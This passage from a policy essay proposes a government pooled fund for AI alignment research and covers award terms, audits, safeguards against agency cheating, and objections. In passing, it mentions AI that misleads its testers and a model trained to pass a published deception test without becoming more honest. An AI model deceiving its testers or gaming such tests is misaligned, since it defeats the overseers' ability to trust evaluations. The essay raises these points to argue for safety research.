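| Deceptive behaviour | DARPA | Military AI could mislead its testers | 4.5 | 18 | 15 |
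| Bargaining between rival companies' agents | NIST | Companies would need common standards | 1.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | | | 24 | 96 | 80 |

Each award is worth $1.5 million over three years, and about 240 projects would be running by the third year. The agencies should find the terms attractive because, in the three-agency illustration, $1 million of an agency's own money would put $5 million into the shared topic. The agency would value that at 6.0, compared with 2.0 if it spent the $1 million on its own mission.

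The board revises the list every six months, as DARPA and NSF plan to do with AI Forge's challenges. It removes a question when an agency starts a large enough programme on it or someone publishes a good answer. Existing awards run for their full three years, so students do not lose their salaries when the list changes.

Such generous terms would tempt agencies to cheat. DARPA could close a $10 million programme on deception, wait for the question to appear on the list, and reopen it for $2 million of its own money. To prevent this, the law could limit pool money to agencies that keep their own safety spending at or above their average for the previous three years. An agency could still relabel other work as safety research to reach that average, so auditors would have to check its project list as well as the pool's awards.

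Companies might also donate in the hope of influencing which projects are chosen. A bill that Lieu and Obernolte introduced in February 2026 includes a useful safeguard for NSF prizes. It would let NSF accept outside money to run the competitions but bar the NSF director from considering that support when choosing winners, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026). The House had not voted on the bill.

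Each year GAO picks 20 of the 80 awards at random and checks whether each project addresses the question it was meant to answer. If the auditors reject at least two, they read the other 60. The chance of this full review is 92% if 14 of the 80 awards are off the subject, which is roughly the error rate in the nanotechnology audits, and 6% if only two are. An agency repays the pool for any award the auditors reject, which gives it a reason to be careful.

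Congress would also have to find the $100 million for the pool. Scientific American (2026) reports that the White House plans to draw its $5 billion for AI in science from NSF, NASA and other agencies. If Congress took the pool's money from NSF's computing grants, it could weaken the basic research that alignment theorists depend on.

### Objections to paying for alignment research

The board could choose the wrong questions. Experts disagree even about interpretability, and the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges the sceptics while arguing for more money for it. The board could reduce the risk by backing several approaches to each question and keeping some money for ideas it had not asked for.

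A board could also make many mistakes at first and still match the value of spending on a mission topic. In the three-agency illustration, the first dollars spent on the neglected topic were worth six times as much as those spent on a mission topic, so the board would break even if one in six of its early dollars went to a question that valuable and the rest achieved nothing. It would need to choose better as it spent more, which is a good reason to start with less than $100 million.

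A shortage of researchers is another reason to start small. At the prices Myers found in medicine, $120 million would pay for three-year grants to about 120 people who already work on a question, or to 30 who would have to change subject. Computer scientists may be easier to attract than medical researchers. Britain's Alignment Project funded about 60 projects in its first round, so funding 80 in one year seems possible, but it might be hard to find 80 good ones every year. The pool could begin with $30 million and grow if the board had to turn away strong proposals.

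The objection that safety research will make AI more powerful is harder to answer, because some officials hope it will. NSF's Erwin Gianchandani said AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". The Federation of American Scientists argues that interpretability could help developers correct outdated facts in a model without harming its performance. The Federation also expects better understanding to encourage people to use AI in high-stakes work, which could increase the harm if that understanding turned out to be wrong.

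The board could exclude proposals whose main benefit is better performance, as NSF did in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but some insights that help improve performance would still spread. If researchers published all of a test for deception, a developer could train a model to pass it without making the model more honest, so the board might let researchers keep part of the test private. The pool would probably still do more for safety than for capabilities, since companies already spend far more than $120 million a year on making AI more capable.

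Companies might also do the safety research without public money. They have published a good deal on interpretability, but the Federation of American Scientists cites company researchers who say the field still needs significant investment in basic science. Those researchers are not neutral, because their employers would benefit from that investment. Every six months, the board could check what companies had published and remove any question they were covering well. It should not count secret work, because outsiders cannot check or build on it.

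Companies might cut their own research once the government paid for it. This risk would be smallest if the pool concentrated on theory and on research whose findings a company would rather not publish, such as evidence that its own model deceives testers.

### The case for leaving the choice to agencies

Supporters of decentralised funding could accept these answers and still oppose the pool. An official list of gaps would influence far more funding than the pool itself provides. NSF's reviewers might turn down a proposal on a listed question because they think the pool should pay for it, and one on an unlisted question because the board did not think it important. A White House that controlled appointments to the board could then steer the whole field. In *Team Science needs Teamwork*, Daniel Correa, who heads the Federation of American Scientists, says that science needs a "diverse ecosystem"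 with many kinds of funding. He is writing about independent laboratories, but his point also applies to a pool.

But the pool would be small, equal to about 3.5% of the AI research funding that agencies requested for fiscal 2026, and the agencies would decide how to spend the rest. Four agencies would run the pool's competitions, so their reviewers could favour different methods. A board that chose both the questions and the winners would lose much more of the benefit of having many funders.

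Defenders could also point out that the White House has already asked agencies to identify the gaps in their fields. Program managers who know a subject well might fill those gaps without a board, as some did for cyber-physical systems. The climate programme is a reason not to rely on this, because its agencies knew for years that they were neglecting research on people and still did not close the gap.

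Congress could test the defenders' argument by publishing the list a year before funding the pool. If agencies funded the listed questions themselves, the pool would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the board would have a year's evidence of where to spend first. But the delay could be harmful if AI systems keep improving faster than the methods for controlling them.
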